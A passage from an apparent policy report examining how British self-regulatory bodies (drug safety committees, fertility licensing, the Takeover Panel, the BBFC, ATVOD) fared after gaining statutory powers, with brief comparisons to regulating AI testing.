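| 1970 | Voluntary | 714 | 60 |
| January to August 1971 | Voluntary | 554 | 69 |
| September to December 1971 | Statutory | 147 | 37 |
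| 1 January to 13 March 1972 | Statutory | 86 | 36 |

Submissions probably dropped because companies had hurried to use the old system while they could. They rose in the first eight months of 1971, when a company that got a drug onto the market before the deadline could expect a licence of right for it. The heavier paperwork may then have slowed the next batch. Companies are unlikely to have withdrawn their cooperation, because they could not lawfully market a new drug without going through the new committee. The statutory figures cover only about six months, and the two committees may have counted submissions slightly differently, so the figures are a poor guide to the long run. They do suggest that companies respond to a law's start date as well as its content.

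Historians have found no general breakdown in relations. Mikami (2017) writes in *Orphans in the Market* that the British government and domestic drug makers remained cooperative throughout the move from voluntary to legal control. His main example is trien, a drug for Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder. In the mid-1970s a Cambridge doctor, J. M. Walshe, had to make it in his laboratory because no company would manufacture it. In 1978 the health department obtained a trial certificate itself and worked with the government's chemistry laboratory and a company to produce the drug. The regulator's parent department thus took on a burden that the Act would normally have placed on a manufacturer. One rare drug is thin evidence about a whole industry, but the case shows that officials could still work out practical solutions with a company after the law changed.

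### What companies said about the Act in 1980

In February 1980, Hartley and Maynard, two economists at the University of York, posted a questionnaire to 25 firms. The industry's trade association had chosen some of the major ones, and the researchers picked others at random. They received 16 completed questionnaires, which covered 17 of the 25 firms (68 percent) because two had merged. The respondents employed almost three quarters of the British industry's workforce.

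There are good reasons to be cautious about the results. The study was published by the Office of Health Economics, which the industry's trade association founded in 1962. The survey left out patients and doctors. It also left out companies that had closed or quit the British market since the Act, and those might have had the worst experiences. The companies surveyed wanted the law loosened, so they had a motive to exaggerate its drawbacks, which makes any favourable answer more believable.

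Every respondent named longer development times as one of the Act's main effects, and 13 of the 16 ranked it first. The median company thought the Act had delayed the marketing of its drugs by two years. Only two respondents listed better patient safety among the main effects, and neither ranked it higher than fourth. All 16 respondents thought the Act was too bureaucratic. A typical application to sell a drug based on a new chemical ran to about 2,500 pages, in addition to about 1,600 for the trial certificate, and a company might have to send 18 to 20 copies.

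The researchers also collected dates for 47 products, which allows a partial check on these complaints. In the voluntary period, the regulator took a little under eight months in total to deal with applications for trials and for marketing. For drugs that companies began developing in 1968 or later, it took about 15 months. This is the firmest evidence in the study, because it comes from dated events and measures only the regulator's part of the process. In their questionnaire answers, the companies put the two waits at more than 20 months, which is longer than their records show.

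The estimate of the overall delay is much weaker. Drugs that reached the market by 1968 or 1969 had taken 5 years and 4 months from first synthesis, while drugs begun before 1968 but marketed in 1970 or later had taken 9 years and 11 months. Hartley and Maynard attributed half of the difference to the Act, a proportion they took from the companies' own replies. But their grouping would have produced a large difference without any new law, because slow projects were bound to end up in the second group. A drug begun in 1963, for example, went into the first group if it was sold in 1968 and the second if it was sold in 1972.

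Hartley and Maynard's best guess at the cost to industry was about £32 million a year, or £25 million after allowing for checks that companies would have made anyway. The lower figure was about 11 percent of what the industry spent on research and development. Nearly half of the £32 million was profit lost through delay, based on eight companies' estimates of what a delay cost them per product. They used the average, £2.7 million, which one company's estimate of £15 million had pulled well above the median of £0.5 million. Using the median would have brought the total nearer £20 million. That may be too low, but the difference comes largely from a single reply.

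No company wanted to keep the Act exactly as it was, but despite their many criticisms, none asked for it to be abolished. Hartley and Maynard found this surprising, and suggested that companies thought abolition unrealistic because other countries would go on regulating them. One respondent said it would have to carry out all the extra tests for overseas approval anyway, particularly in the United States. Some companies may also have valued a rule that kept out badly run competitors.

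Only 15 of the 83 major manufacturers in Britain were British-owned. Americans owned 37 and other Europeans owned 31. AISI also deals mainly with foreign companies, and the drug industry shows that such companies can accept compulsory British checks for the sake of the British market. However, one foreign-owned company that declined to fill in the questionnaire wrote that the Act was "far more of a liability than an asset" to the industry.

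### Trials abroad, and the exemption scheme

Companies could legally avoid part of the Act by running early clinical trials in another country, where permission came sooner or required less evidence, and bringing the drug back to Britain later. Respondents mentioned West Germany, Scandinavia and the United States most often. Among British-owned companies, the median share of research and development done in Britain fell from 100 percent in 1968 to 80 percent in 1979. None of the foreign-owned companies reported a fall.

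The Act was probably not the only cause, since British companies were also expanding overseas and wanted doctors there to know their products. But companies complained mainly about the trial certificate. They had to produce expensive long-term animal studies before they knew whether a drug did anything useful in patients, and most drugs fail. They wanted to postpone some of those studies until a first trial had shown the drug was worth pursuing. Twelve asked for more flexibility, especially over trial certificates. One suggestion was to let a company proceed if it heard nothing from the health department within, say, three months.

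The government soon introduced something similar. From 1981 a company could send the regulator a summary of its data and begin a trial without a certificate if the regulator did not object within 35 days. The foreword to Hartley and Maynard's study, written in January 1982, reported that these exemptions had already substantially reduced delays to clinical trials.

The exemption scheme shifted the burden of a slow decision from the company to the regulator. Companies had previously waited in a queue for a certificate, but under the exemption a trial could go ahead unless the regulator found a problem quickly. That is reasonable when a trial is small, doctors are watching the patients and somebody can stop it. The same rule would be much riskier for general sale, which still required a product licence.

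Companies ranked a shortage of qualified staff at the licensing authority as the most important reason applications took longer than they used to, just ahead of increased requirements. The health department's medicines division had 282 staff and 20 vacancies. One company estimated that experts had examined its application on only about 20 days of the many months it waited. If that was typical, much of the delay that companies blamed on the Act came from understaffing at the regulator.

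### Primodos, and the price of good relations

Companies may have cooperated so readily because the regulator rarely embarrassed them. Bill Inman, the doctor who ran the yellow card system, first learned of a dangerous drug when one that widened blood vessels was found to cause jaundice. He later recalled that the company agreed to remove it voluntarily and the committee sought no publicity. This policy protected cooperative companies from bad press. Owen Wade, who helped lead the committee's work on side effects, came to regret it because he thought publicity would have shown doctors why reporting mattered. Doctors may have reported only a tenth of the serious reactions they suspected.

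Olszynko-Gryn and other historians examine what this approach meant for Primodos, hormone tablets that the German company Schering sold as a pregnancy test. The tablets would cause bleeding if a woman was not pregnant, so no bleeding meant that she probably was. In 1967 a paediatrician, Isabel Gal, suggested in *Nature* that such tests might cause spina bifida. By then a urine test could detect pregnancy without the woman having to take anything.

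Inman doubted Gal's methods but did not dismiss her concern. He agreed privately that hormone tests were not essential, and hoped that manufacturers would stop promoting them once her paper appeared, but they did not. The committee began a study of birth defects, but a lack of staff and equipment slowed it, and doctors kept prescribing the tablets. An estimated 100,000 women took hormone pregnancy tests in 1971. The regulator issued its first warning in 1975, after the *Sunday Times* covered the story. Inman admitted in a letter that year that the committee was "defenceless" over the eight-year delay. Schering withdrew Primodos from the British market in 1978, citing commercial reasons.

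Norway acted sooner than Britain on much the same evidence. In February 1970 its regulator told Schering's distributor that it would no longer approve hormone drugs as pregnancy tests, because harmless methods existed. Norwegian law required a new medicine to meet a real medical need and to improve on what was already available, so the regulator could remove an unnecessary product without first proving that it was dangerous. In Britain a junior health minister, Roland Moyle, argued in 1978 that once the Medicines Act was in force, the department would have had to show that Primodos was harmful or something of that sort, and it lacked the evidence. The Act had let old drugs, including Primodos, stay on sale without review.

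Nobody has established that Primodos harmed anyone. An official expert group concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not support a causal link with birth defects. The historians leave that question open and argue instead that regulators had little reason to tolerate even a small risk from a product that patients did not need. This argument seems sound to me, and the comparison with Norway shows that someone could have acted on it at the time.

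It is harder to say how far the committee's closeness to industry was to blame, because Inman had other reasons for caution. Primodos contained the same kinds of hormones as the contraceptive pill, and he feared that a public warning would frighten women into giving up the pill. He had seen a similar alarm in December 1969, when the committee briefed drug companies confidentially about blood clots and the pill before it told doctors. The news leaked within hours, and family doctors were furious to learn of the danger from worried patients.

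The historians also cite the sociologist John Abraham, who has argued that officials treated the industry's interests as important from the start and consulted companies closely. Exports gave them a reason to, especially during the economic troubles of the mid-1970s. But legal powers did not cause the Primodos delay, which began under the voluntary committee and continued for four years under the statutory one. The same people were still dealing with the same companies in much the same way, as the voluntary committee had asked in 1965.

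### Fertility clinics and the "Interim" authority

In 1984, a government inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory licensing authority for fertility treatment. Doctors and scientists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority without waiting for the statutory body.

Fertility clinics and embryo researchers had a stronger reason to want a law than drug companies did. Early in 1985 the MP Enoch Powell had introduced a bill to ban research on human embryos. It ran out of parliamentary time, but a ban remained a real possibility. A licensing law would protect research that Parliament might otherwise forbid, whereas for drug companies legislation meant more paperwork for something they could already do. A clinic that openly defied the voluntary authority also risked helping people who wanted to stop the research, so others in the field had good reason to press it to comply.

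That pressure did not always work. The authority had a dispute with one clinic over how many eggs or embryos doctors should place in a patient at once. Using more raises the chance of pregnancy, but also of triplets or quadruplets, who are often born dangerously early. The clinic could attract patients with a higher success rate, while other hospitals' maternity and intensive care wards would bear much of the cost of multiple births. By Ofcom's test, self-regulation would be likely to struggle in such a case, because a single member can gain by breaking the common rule. The authority could withhold its approval, but the clinic could lawfully treat patients without it.

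The authority later renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, and the HFEA took over its work in 1991. Creating or keeping a human embryo outside the body without a licence became a crime. A clinic that rejected the regulator's conditions now risked losing its right to offer IVF.

Parliament broke more sharply with the voluntary system for fertility treatment than it had for medicines. The drug committee's members had carried on after the law changed, but the 1990 Act barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA. The Act also imposed a strict duty of confidentiality. Drug companies had welcomed secrecy because it protected their commercial data, whereas this duty was meant to protect patients. It got in the way of care because clinics had trouble sharing information with a patient's own doctor, and Parliament had to relax it in 1992.

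Both voluntary bodies were stopgaps. The drug committee lasted less than eight years and the fertility authority about six, and companies and clinics had good reason throughout to expect a law. Cooperating gave them a chance to influence its contents and a record of good behaviour to show Parliament. Neither case is good evidence of how long voluntary cooperation lasts when no law is coming. The pesticides scheme is better evidence, because it ran for decades before ministers replaced it in 1986.

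## How did the Takeover Panel and the film classifiers keep their working methods after gaining legal powers?

The Takeover Panel kept its working methods because Parliament let it go on writing its own rules and made its rulings hard to challenge in court. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) kept its examiners and guidelines, but it had to accept an independent appeals committee, which overruled it on sex videos. For five months in 2009 and 2010, the law behind the BBFC's powers was unenforceable because of a mistake officials had made 25 years earlier. Most large companies carried on as before, although the number of videos submitted for rating fell.

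### How the Panel ruled on bids without a statute

In a takeover bid, one company offers to buy another's shares, usually against a deadline. By the 1950s, directors of target companies were blocking bids without asking their own shareholders. The Bank of England issued guidance in 1959, and when that proved too weak, the City's institutions set up the Takeover Panel in March 1968, according to Mukwiri's *The Myth of Tactical Litigation in UK Takeovers*. The Panel tries to make sure that shareholders get equal terms, enough information and the final say, but it doesn't judge whether a takeover is a good idea.

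The best account of how the non-statutory Panel worked is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987), known as *Datafin*. The Panel had about a dozen members. Bodies representing banks, insurers, pension funds, accountants and industry appointed most of them, and the Bank of England chose the chairman and deputy chairman. A full-time staff, known as the executive, answered questions and gave rulings while a bid was under way. Companies in doubt had to ask the executive, and the Panel did not accept a lawyer's opinion instead.

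*Marriage guidance*, Power's 2005 profile of the Panel's director-general, reports that the Panel was not bound by its own precedents and that its senior executives were on loan from City firms. They therefore knew the tactics that bidders were currently using. A drawback was that they also expected to return to those firms.

City firms obeyed because defying the Panel could put them out of business. The Stock Exchange's rules treated a breach of the takeover code as misconduct. The Exchange could expel a member for it, and the member could not reopen the Panel's findings. The Exchange could also refuse to list a company's shares. Outsiders were not much freer, because the trade department expected anyone bidding for a public company to use an authorised share dealer, and dealers had to follow the code. The department let bidders send out an offer without a dealer only in exceptional cases.

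The Panel was voluntary in that no statute mentioned its powers, but a bidder who ignored it would struggle to find anyone to handle the bid. By contrast, no exchange or trade body will shut out an AI developer that declines AISI's tests.

### The Datafin case

In the autumn of 1986, Norton Opax and Datafin were competing to buy McCorquodale, a printing company. Datafin was a new company formed by some of McCorquodale's managers. The Kuwait Investment Office, a large investor, had underwritten part of Norton Opax's bid and stood to earn about £350,000 in fees if the bid succeeded and £35,000 if it failed. On 17 November it bought about 2.4 million McCorquodale shares at half a penny more than Datafin's final offer, and committed them to Norton Opax. Three days later Norton Opax announced that it had 50.2 percent of the shares.

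Datafin complained that Norton Opax and the Kuwaiti investors were acting together and had broken the code's limits on what a bidder and its allies could pay. The Panel took evidence, including from other investors who had bought at about the same price, and rejected the complaint on 24 November, one week after the purchase. Datafin went to court the next morning.

The Panel's lawyers argued that the courts could not review its decisions because its power came from neither legislation nor the Crown. They also warned that losing bidders would sue to cause delay, and that even a hopeless case would unsettle the market while it lasted. The judges rejected the argument about power. Sir John Donaldson, who presided, wrote that the Panel worked "without visible means of legal support" but had plenty of invisible support. The government had chosen to build its own regulation of takeovers around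 the Panel, so the Panel was exercising public power and the courts could review it.

The judges took the warning about delay seriously. A Panel ruling would stand unless a court set it aside, and Donaldson said that the Panel and the bidders should ignore any pending application for review. He expected the courts to let a bid run its course and to step in later, if at all, usually by declaring what a rule meant so that the Panel would not repeat a mistake. He thought a court would quash a decision only if the Panel had acted unfairly.

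Datafin lost after a hearing that began the day it first went to court and ended six days later. The judges gave their full reasons on 5 December.

After this, a company that sued the Panel could win the legal argument and still lose the takeover, so it had little reason to sue. This restraint also let poor decisions stand. In a later case brought by the brewer Guinness, the Court of Appeal called the Panel's actions "insensitive and unwise" but did not overturn them, as Mukwiri recounts. The court also declined to intervene in a case brought by the Fayed family.

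### Why the Panel resisted a law, and what the law gave it

Even with the courts holding back, the Panel did not want a statute. In its 1987 annual report, it argued that legal rules would have to be either weaker than the code or just as broad but with no freedom to soften them when they produced a harsh result. The Panel valued its ability to improvise. In 2000, when speculation was pushing up the shares of Hyder, a Welsh utility company with two rival bidders, the Panel told both bidders to submit sealed bids, although no rule in the code provided for this in the circumstances.

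The Panel also feared tactical litigation, meaning lawsuits that companies bring to delay or wreck a bid. The European Commission first formally proposed a takeover directive in 1989 and revised it in 1996. As late as 1999, the Panel wrote that only "having no Directive at all" would eliminate the risk of more lawsuits.

Britain also wanted some common European rules because they would make cross-border takeovers easier. The Panel and the trade department therefore spent years negotiating protections into the draft directive, and by 2003 the Panel felt they had resolved many of its concerns. The directive that governments adopted in 2004 left national courts free to decline to hear cases about a bid. Temporary regulations applied the directive in Britain from 20 May 2006 until Part 28 of the Companies Act replaced them in April 2007.

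Part 28 gave the Panel most of the powers of a conventional regulator:

- The *Companies Act 2006* told the Panel to make rules carrying out the directive, and allowed it to make others on takeovers and mergers. Ministers did not have to approve them.
- The Panel's rulings became legally binding, and it could order companies to obey them.
- It could demand documents and information. A confidentiality duty restricted what it could pass on about the businesses concerned.
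- If a company refused to comply, the Panel could ask a court to enforce its demand or ruling.
- For breaches of certain rules, it could order a company to compensate shareholders, as Private Funds CFO's *Powers of the panel* explains.

Other clauses kept disputes away from the courts. A company that disliked a ruling had to go first to the Panel's Hearings Committee and then to a separate Takeover Appeal Board. Breaking a takeover rule did not make a deal void or give anyone a right to sue for breach of statutory duty. With a few exceptions, the Panel and its staff were not liable for damages for their regulatory work unless they had acted in bad faith.

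The Act also dealt with the Panel's complaint from 1987 by letting the Panel make rules that it could waive or modify in particular cases, as long as it gave reasons. A regulator that had to apply every rule as written would probably have lost much of what the City liked about the old Panel.

### Did the lawsuits come?

The Takeover Panel's legal powers do not appear to have led to more litigation. Writing soon after the Act took effect, Mukwiri found that takeovers had "very rarely, if at all" led to litigation, either since 1968 or since the directive came in, though he gives no count of cases. The Panel oversaw 143 bids in the 2006/07 financial year, according to Private Funds CFO, which was enough for a rise in litigation to be noticeable.

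In Mukwiri's examples, companies obeyed the Panel. In June 2006 a consortium led by Goldman Sachs was still considering its options after BAA, the airport operator, had rejected its proposal. The Panel ordered the consortium either to announce a firm intention to bid or to say that it would not, which would bar it from bidding for six months. The consortium complied. But the temporary regulations had begun only two weeks earlier, and companies had obeyed similar rulings for decades, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of the law.

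The evidence has other weaknesses. Mukwiri studied a very short period, and he cites another legal scholar, T. Ogowewo, who thought there was much more room to challenge the Panel through judicial review than people had assumed. The courts had also been able to review the Panel's decisions since Datafin, so the Act changed less than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

Mukwiri concludes that the Panel had little evidence for its fears of litigation. This is slightly unfair to the Panel, because its years of complaints did much to bring about the Act's limits on litigation. Without those limits, companies might well have used the courts more. The record supports the narrower claim that a regulator can gain legal powers without a wave of lawsuits when the law is written to prevent one.

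### From film censor to designated authority

The film industry founded the BBFC in 1912 as the British Board of Film Censors. Local councils licensed cinemas and could ban a film in their own area, so distributors wanted one national body whose judgement the councils would accept. Most councils came to rely on it. Like the Panel, the BBFC was a voluntary body that relied partly on others' legal powers to enforce its decisions.

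The Board had little hold over video distributors in the early 1980s because councils did not license home viewing. The Video Recordings Act 1984 made it an offence to supply most recordings without a certificate. Sport, music, religious and educational videos were exempt unless they contained certain sexual or violent material. The offence was much easier to prove than obscenity because a prosecutor only had to show that the video had no certificate. Under the old law, juries had sometimes acquitted sellers because they did not find a video obscene. Ed Vaizey, then an opposition spokesman, told the Commons that the Act had produced about 2,600 successful prosecutions by the end of 2009 (Hansard, 2010).

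The Home Secretary designated the British Board of Film Classification to classify video recordings in September 1985. Its examiners continued to classify using the Board's own guidelines. Parliament set only general criteria. The Board had to consider that people would watch the recordings at home, and from 1994 it also had to give special regard to any harm they might cause to viewers or, through viewers' behaviour, to society.

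Distributors pay the Board a fee for each work they submit, and the 1984 Act required ministers to approve the scale of charges. The Board had no rival, so a distributor who disliked a decision could not take the video to a more lenient classifier. This limited any temptation for the Board to favour the distributors whose fees funded it.

According to Vaizey, the Board cut or refused about 12 percent of videos at the peak, soon after the Act, and about 4 percent by 2010. He thought distributors had learned what the Board would accept and edited their videos before submitting them. Another MP suggested that the Board had become more tolerant. Both explanations are probably right, since by then the Board had passed several of the films that had caused the original panic, some of them uncut.

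### The sex videos dispute

Under the 1984 Act, the Home Secretary could designate a classifier only if it had adequate arrangements for appeals. The Board therefore had a Video Appeals Committee, which considered each disputed video afresh and could replace the Board's decision with its own. In the best-known case, the committee's members were a former senior prosecutor, a child psychiatrist, a legal author and two novelists, Nina Bawden and Fay Weldon.

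The case concerned the R18 category, for videos that only Britain's 80 or so licensed sex shops could sell. The High Court's *R v Video Appeals Committee of British Board of Film Classification* (2000) gives the history. For years the Board had required distributors to remove the most explicit scenes. In 1996 a Home Office minister told the Board that this strictness was feeding a black market, and early in 1997 the Board began a trial of looser standards. The police, customs officers and the Home Office then objected that courts might find the newly permitted material obscene. By November the Board had returned to its old standards.

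The Board still wrote its own guidelines, but officials had clearly influenced them, first in one direction and then in the other. Its letter of designation forbade it to classify anything obscene, so it could hardly ignore a warning from the police. The Takeover Panel did not have this problem, because nobody else was interpreting a criminal law that covered the same conduct.

In 1998 the appeals committee overruled the Board's refusal to classify a video called *Makin' Whoopee!*. When the committee later allowed seven more explicit videos by four votes to one, the Board took it to court. The Board argued that children might see the videos at home, and that certificates should be refused until somebody could measure the risk. The distributors replied that the law required the committee to give special weight to harm, but not to treat an unmeasured risk as decisive.

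The judge ruled for the distributors, holding that the committee was entitled to find the risk to children insignificant "on present evidence", according to The Independent's *Judge allows sex shops to sell hard-core videos*. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, told Parliament that he was "extremely disappointed" and began a consultation (Hansard (2000)). The Board decided not to appeal, and the BBC reported that the Board would now consider similar films for the R18 category.

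The Board was more successful in court in 2008, in a case over *Manhunt 2*, a violent video game that it had refused to classify. The main issue was whether the appeals committee had to consider potential harm or only actual harm (5RB, *British Board of Film Classification v Video Appeals Committee*, 2008). The judge found that the committee had misdirected itself, but the committee reheard the appeal and still allowed the game.

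AI testers face much the same dispute about unmeasured risk. A test may show that a model can do something dangerous without showing how often people would use it that way. If a law on AI testing did not specify what to do in such cases, an appeals body or a judge would have to decide, and might disagree with the testers.

### Five months without a video law

In August 2009, officials preparing to amend the Video Recordings Act found that it was unenforceable because Britain had not notified the European Commission of the draft Act in 1983 or 1984, as a European directive required. The culture minister asked prosecutors to drop their cases and not start new ones. Until Parliament fixed the mistake, a shop could sell an unrated video, or sell an 18-rated one to a child, without committing an offence under the Act.

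Large distributors immediately promised to continue as before. The British Video Association, which represented 90 percent of the industry, said its members would keep submitting titles and would not release banned or uncut versions, according to MCV's *Age ratings law in disarray*. They seem to have kept their promise, since BBFC (2010) reported that the "vast majority" of distributors continued to submit works throughout the gap and that retailers still restricted sales by age.

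Vaizey told the Commons that submissions were still down, by 11 percent in September, 20 percent in October and 38 percent in the first half of November. The gap in the law probably caused some of the drop, but the figures do not show how much. Submissions were already falling for the third year in a row, and half of November is a short period. Don Foster, a Liberal Democrat working from the same BBFC briefing, also took the 11 percent figure as covering the whole year to September.

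Most distributors may have kept submitting videos despite the large fall in titles. A few companies that each released a lot of pornography could have caused much of the fall by no longer submitting. The debate contains no breakdown by company or type of video.

MPs had plenty of examples of the effects of the law's absence. Officials in Milton Keynes had to return 550 unrated DVDs to a seller, who was then free to supply them. In Cheltenham, a newsagent displayed unrated pornography above an ice cream cabinet. Manchester dropped three cases involving 3,000 videos, and Brent could not prosecute three high street shops over the sale of age-restricted games to children. Some of these offences may have happened before August. Those would show what the authorities could no longer punish, but not how sellers responded to the gap. Children had also been able to buy adult titles when the law was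 enforceable, and there had been more than 200 prosecutions for under-age sales in the previous two years.

Compliance in these months is weak evidence that a voluntary system would have lasted, because everyone knew that the law was coming back. The government notified the Commission on 10 September and introduced a bill on 15 December, as soon as the compulsory waiting period allowed, and the *Video Recordings Act 2010* received Royal Assent on 21 January. A distributor who pressed thousands of unrated discs in October might have had to withdraw them by February. Companies had also spent 25 years building classification into their release schedules and had little reason to remove it for a few months.

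But companies did have commercial reasons to want ratings. In research for the BBFC, 71 percent of adults said they used ratings at least some of the time when deciding what to buy. The Board's voluntary scheme for downloads and streaming had issued over 8,000 certificates by the end of 2009, and its members included Disney, Warner Brothers and Tesco. The scheme's uptake is better evidence of willing compliance than the gap, although European rules on some on-demand services were about to take effect and may have encouraged companies to join.

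Sellers at the edge of the market had the opposite incentive. Local Government Lawyer's *Appeal court rejects application to quash convictions* reports that two men who pleaded guilty in 2008 admitted having 15,631 unrated recordings for sale, and that the court ordered each of them to hand over £156,370 on top of a fine. Sellers like these would not have submitted videos voluntarily, and small distributors had behaved in much the same way before the 1984 Act. After 25 years of compulsory classification, the law still seems to have mattered most for companies that would never have submitted their videos without it.

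### Why the Panel stayed quick when drug licensing slowed down

Keeping the same experts is not enough to keep a regulator quick. The statutory drug committee kept the voluntary committee's members but became much slower, and it had to work through certificates, licences and hearings that Parliament had designed. The Panel wrote its own procedures and could waive its own rules, which probably helped it stay quick more than keeping the same staff did.

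The staff also mattered because broad rules and quick decisions are safe only when the people making them know the trade. Datafin was suspicious because the Kuwaiti investors had bought their shares through one of Norton Opax's own brokers. The Panel knew that investors often did this, since a bidder's broker tends to know the market for those shares best. A tribunal without that experience might have spent weeks investigating the purchase. Donaldson used the example to explain why judges should be slow to second-guess the Panel.

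The BBFC had less protection than the Panel, because any distributor it refused could appeal for a completely new decision. As a result, the BBFC lost control over what sex shops could sell. Appeals don't seem to have slowed ordinary classification much, because only a tiny share of titles led to one.

Some of the difference in speed would have existed under any statute, because the work also differed. Examiners can watch a film in an afternoon and a takeover bid has a fixed timetable, while a company may need years to produce evidence about a drug.

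Reviewing decisions after the event also suits takeovers better than it would suit some products. If the Panel wrongly lets a bid through, shareholders lose money, which can sometimes be paid back. If a regulator wrongly approved an open-weight model, a court ruling a year later would do little about it.

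## Why did the regulators of on-demand television and premium-rate calls lose their role?

Ofcom took over both regulators' work because it came to think that one organisation could do it better than two, not because companies had stopped cooperating with either regulator. ATVOD, the on-demand television regulator, did spend much of its time arguing with companies about whether the law covered them and what they should pay, and it served less than six years of a ten-year appointment. The premium-rate regulator lasted almost four decades and suggested the takeover itself.

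### How ATVOD became a regulator

ATVOD began as a self-regulatory association of on-demand television companies. Under its code of practice, members took reasonable steps to protect children from unsuitable material and to tell viewers what a programme contained. A European directive then required minimum standards for "television-like" services across the EU. British regulations of December 2009 made Ofcom responsible for these standards and allowed it to delegate the work.

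Ofcom could not appoint ATVOD immediately because ATVOD had no legal power to raise money. The government first had to notify the European Commission of the rules on fees and wait three months (Ofcom and ATVOD, *Regulatory fees for video on demand services*, 2010). Officials had missed the same kind of step with the video law in the 1980s, but this time they waited. The rules took effect on 18 March 2010, and Ofcom designated ATVOD the same day.

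Ofcom's *Designation pursuant to section 368B of the Communications Act 2003* (2010) was to run for ten years, but Ofcom kept control. It could change the terms on 30 days' notice, and the Act let it work alongside ATVOD, replace ATVOD or revoke the designation at any time. ATVOD could resign on six months' notice. By July 2012 ATVOD's board had five independent members and four from the industry, who worked for Sky, NBCUniversal, Channel 4 and Portland TV, a broadcaster of adult programmes.

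### How the scheme worked

The law covered a service if it met five conditions. Its main purpose was to provide programmes comparable to those on television, viewers could watch on demand, it was open to the public, somebody had editorial responsibility for it, and that person or company came under British jurisdiction. The scheme then worked as follows:

1. The company notified ATVOD before launching the service.
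2. It paid ATVOD a fee, and kept a copy of each programme for at least 42 days after removing it from the service.
3. It followed a short set of content rules. These banned incitement to hatred, restricted sponsorship and product placement, and required barriers between children and seriously harmful material.
4. If a company had not notified, ATVOD could demand information and rule that it should have done so. The company could appeal to Ofcom.
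5. If a company broke a rule, ATVOD could order it to remove a programme, restrict access or publish a correction. Only Ofcom could fine the company or suspend the service.

The content rules caused few disputes. In 2011 ATVOD received 493 complaints, formally considered 154 and fully investigated one. According to Ofcom, most complaints were about bills, contracts or technical faults. That investigation concerned Bootybox.TV, a pornography site with free videos that any child could watch. The site stopped operating in Britain after ATVOD ruled against it.

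ATVOD also looked for offending sites itself. Digital TV Europe's *ATVOD highlights adult record* (2012) reports that ATVOD found 13 of 23 adult services in breach of the rules on children's access. Seven then complied, two closed and ATVOD referred the other four to Ofcom.

Finding companies that should have notified was a bigger job. ATVOD's staff looked at complaints, high-profile launches, new broadcast channels, adult services and a European database, according to *ATVOD's Year* by ATVOD's Cathy Taylor. By July 2012 ATVOD had 229 open cases on whether a service fell within the law. It was closing only 10 to 12 a month, so clearing them would have taken more than a year and a half even if no new ones arrived. The delay may have done less harm than the backlog suggests, because ATVOD gave priority to services that seemed to be breaking the content rules or hiding their owners.

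### Disputes over what counted as television

ATVOD ruled that the video sections of several newspaper websites were on-demand programme services. After The Sun's publisher appealed and won, ATVOD withdrew similar rulings against The Independent, The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Telegraph and The Sunday Times, according to Fieldfisher's *Regulation of video on demand services following the Sun Video appeal*.

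The Channel Flip case shows how slow an appeal could be. In April 2011 ATVOD ruled that Channel Flip's website, which offered short comedy videos by television personalities, was an on-demand programme service and that the company had broken the law by not notifying ATVOD. Little was at stake, since the company would only have had to notify, pay a fee and meet a few requirements (Prosser, 2013, *Decision of Co-Regulatory Body on Scope of ‘On-demand Programme Service’ Overturned*).

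Ofcom overturned ATVOD's ruling in December 2012. It had to decide whether the videos were comparable in form and content to normal television programmes, and it used research carried out a year after the ruling. By then the website had changed so much that it no longer resembled the one ATVOD had examined, according to Digital TV Europe's *ATVOD responds to Ofcom Channel Flip decision*. The appeal helped clarify the law but came too late to matter much for the service.

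Ofcom also overturned ATVOD's rulings on the BBC's Top Gear and BBC Food channels on YouTube, but rejected an appeal by the owner of a site called the Business Channel (Advanced Television's *Ofcom overturns ATVOD judgements*). In June 2013 Everton Football Club won its appeal over Everton TV, 14 months after lodging it.

In September 2013 Ofcom reversed two more rulings, on the pornography services Playboy TV and Demand Adult. ATVOD had found that the British company behind them let children reach hardcore material. The company then said that control had passed to a Canadian firm in the same group, and Ofcom later fined it £100,000 for the original breaches. Ofcom accepted evidence that key parts of the business now ran from Canada, so ATVOD's rules no longer applied, though the fine stood. Goldberg (2013) points out in *Ofcom Issues Determinations in Two ODPS Appeals* that the services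 could still reach British customers. A clearer definition of television might have prevented the Channel Flip dispute, but it would not have helped with a company that moved its operations abroad.

ATVOD sometimes ruled without the full facts. It asked BBC Worldwide for all relevant information before ruling on programmes that the company supplied to an Italian pay-TV platform, but BBC Worldwide won its appeal with evidence that ATVOD said it had not seen (Digital TV Europe, *BBC Worldwide wins appeal against ATVOD ruling*, 2012). The media company Vice also won its appeal in 2015 with new evidence, which showed that its foreign parent controlled the video section of its website.

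ATVOD's record on appeal was poor. By August 2012 Ofcom had published decisions on seven appeals. It overturned two of ATVOD's rulings and sent one back for a fresh decision. In the other four it reached the same result as ATVOD, but in three of those it substituted its own decision to correct flaws in the original, which left only one ruling unchanged. Companies probably appealed against the more doubtful rulings, though, and the vast majority of notified services never appealed.

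BT suggested that ATVOD and Ofcom talk informally before ATVOD ruled on new or high-profile cases. Ofcom refused, because it could not judge an appeal fairly if it had already helped to make the decision. That was reasonable, but it meant that Ofcom, which had the final say on the law, could not guide ATVOD through its hardest cases. ATVOD had to guess, and companies had to wait to find out whether it was right. When magazine publishers complained of a 12-month process, Ofcom set itself a target of 60 working days for future appeals.

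### The quarrel over fees

For the first year, ATVOD and Ofcom set a flat fee of £2,900 per service. They had expected about 150 services to share the cost but cut the estimate to 129. Most companies that answered the consultation preferred a flat fee, partly because nobody had reliable revenue figures. A few worried about small local services, but no small provider had said it could not pay.

Small providers complained once the fee was in force. ATVOD later told Ofcom that the fee had caused "a great deal of disquiet" and had damaged its relationship with the industry. Much of the trouble arose because a small company that lost an argument about whether its service resembled television also had to pay the fee. The magazine publishers' association wrote of "an air of distrust" among companies that had thought the law did not apply to them. The Country Channel, an internet channel about rural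 life, said that ATVOD's objectives were financial rather than regulatory.

That accusation was mostly unfair. The law did not let ATVOD set fees above its expected costs, so finding more companies to charge would spread those costs without increasing its budget. Still, each new payer could slightly lower the fees of companies already paying, and some of those companies' staff sat on ATVOD's board. A regulator that decides who must fund it will probably attract this suspicion even if it behaves well.

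In the second year ATVOD linked fees to revenue, with reductions for the smallest companies and a cap for corporate groups, which settled most of the argument over fees. By ATVOD's final year, fees ranged from £96 to £14,135 and the 40 largest providers paid over 93 percent of the total, according to Ofcom's *Regulatory fees for on demand programme services* (2017).

### How Ofcom applied its own tests in 2012

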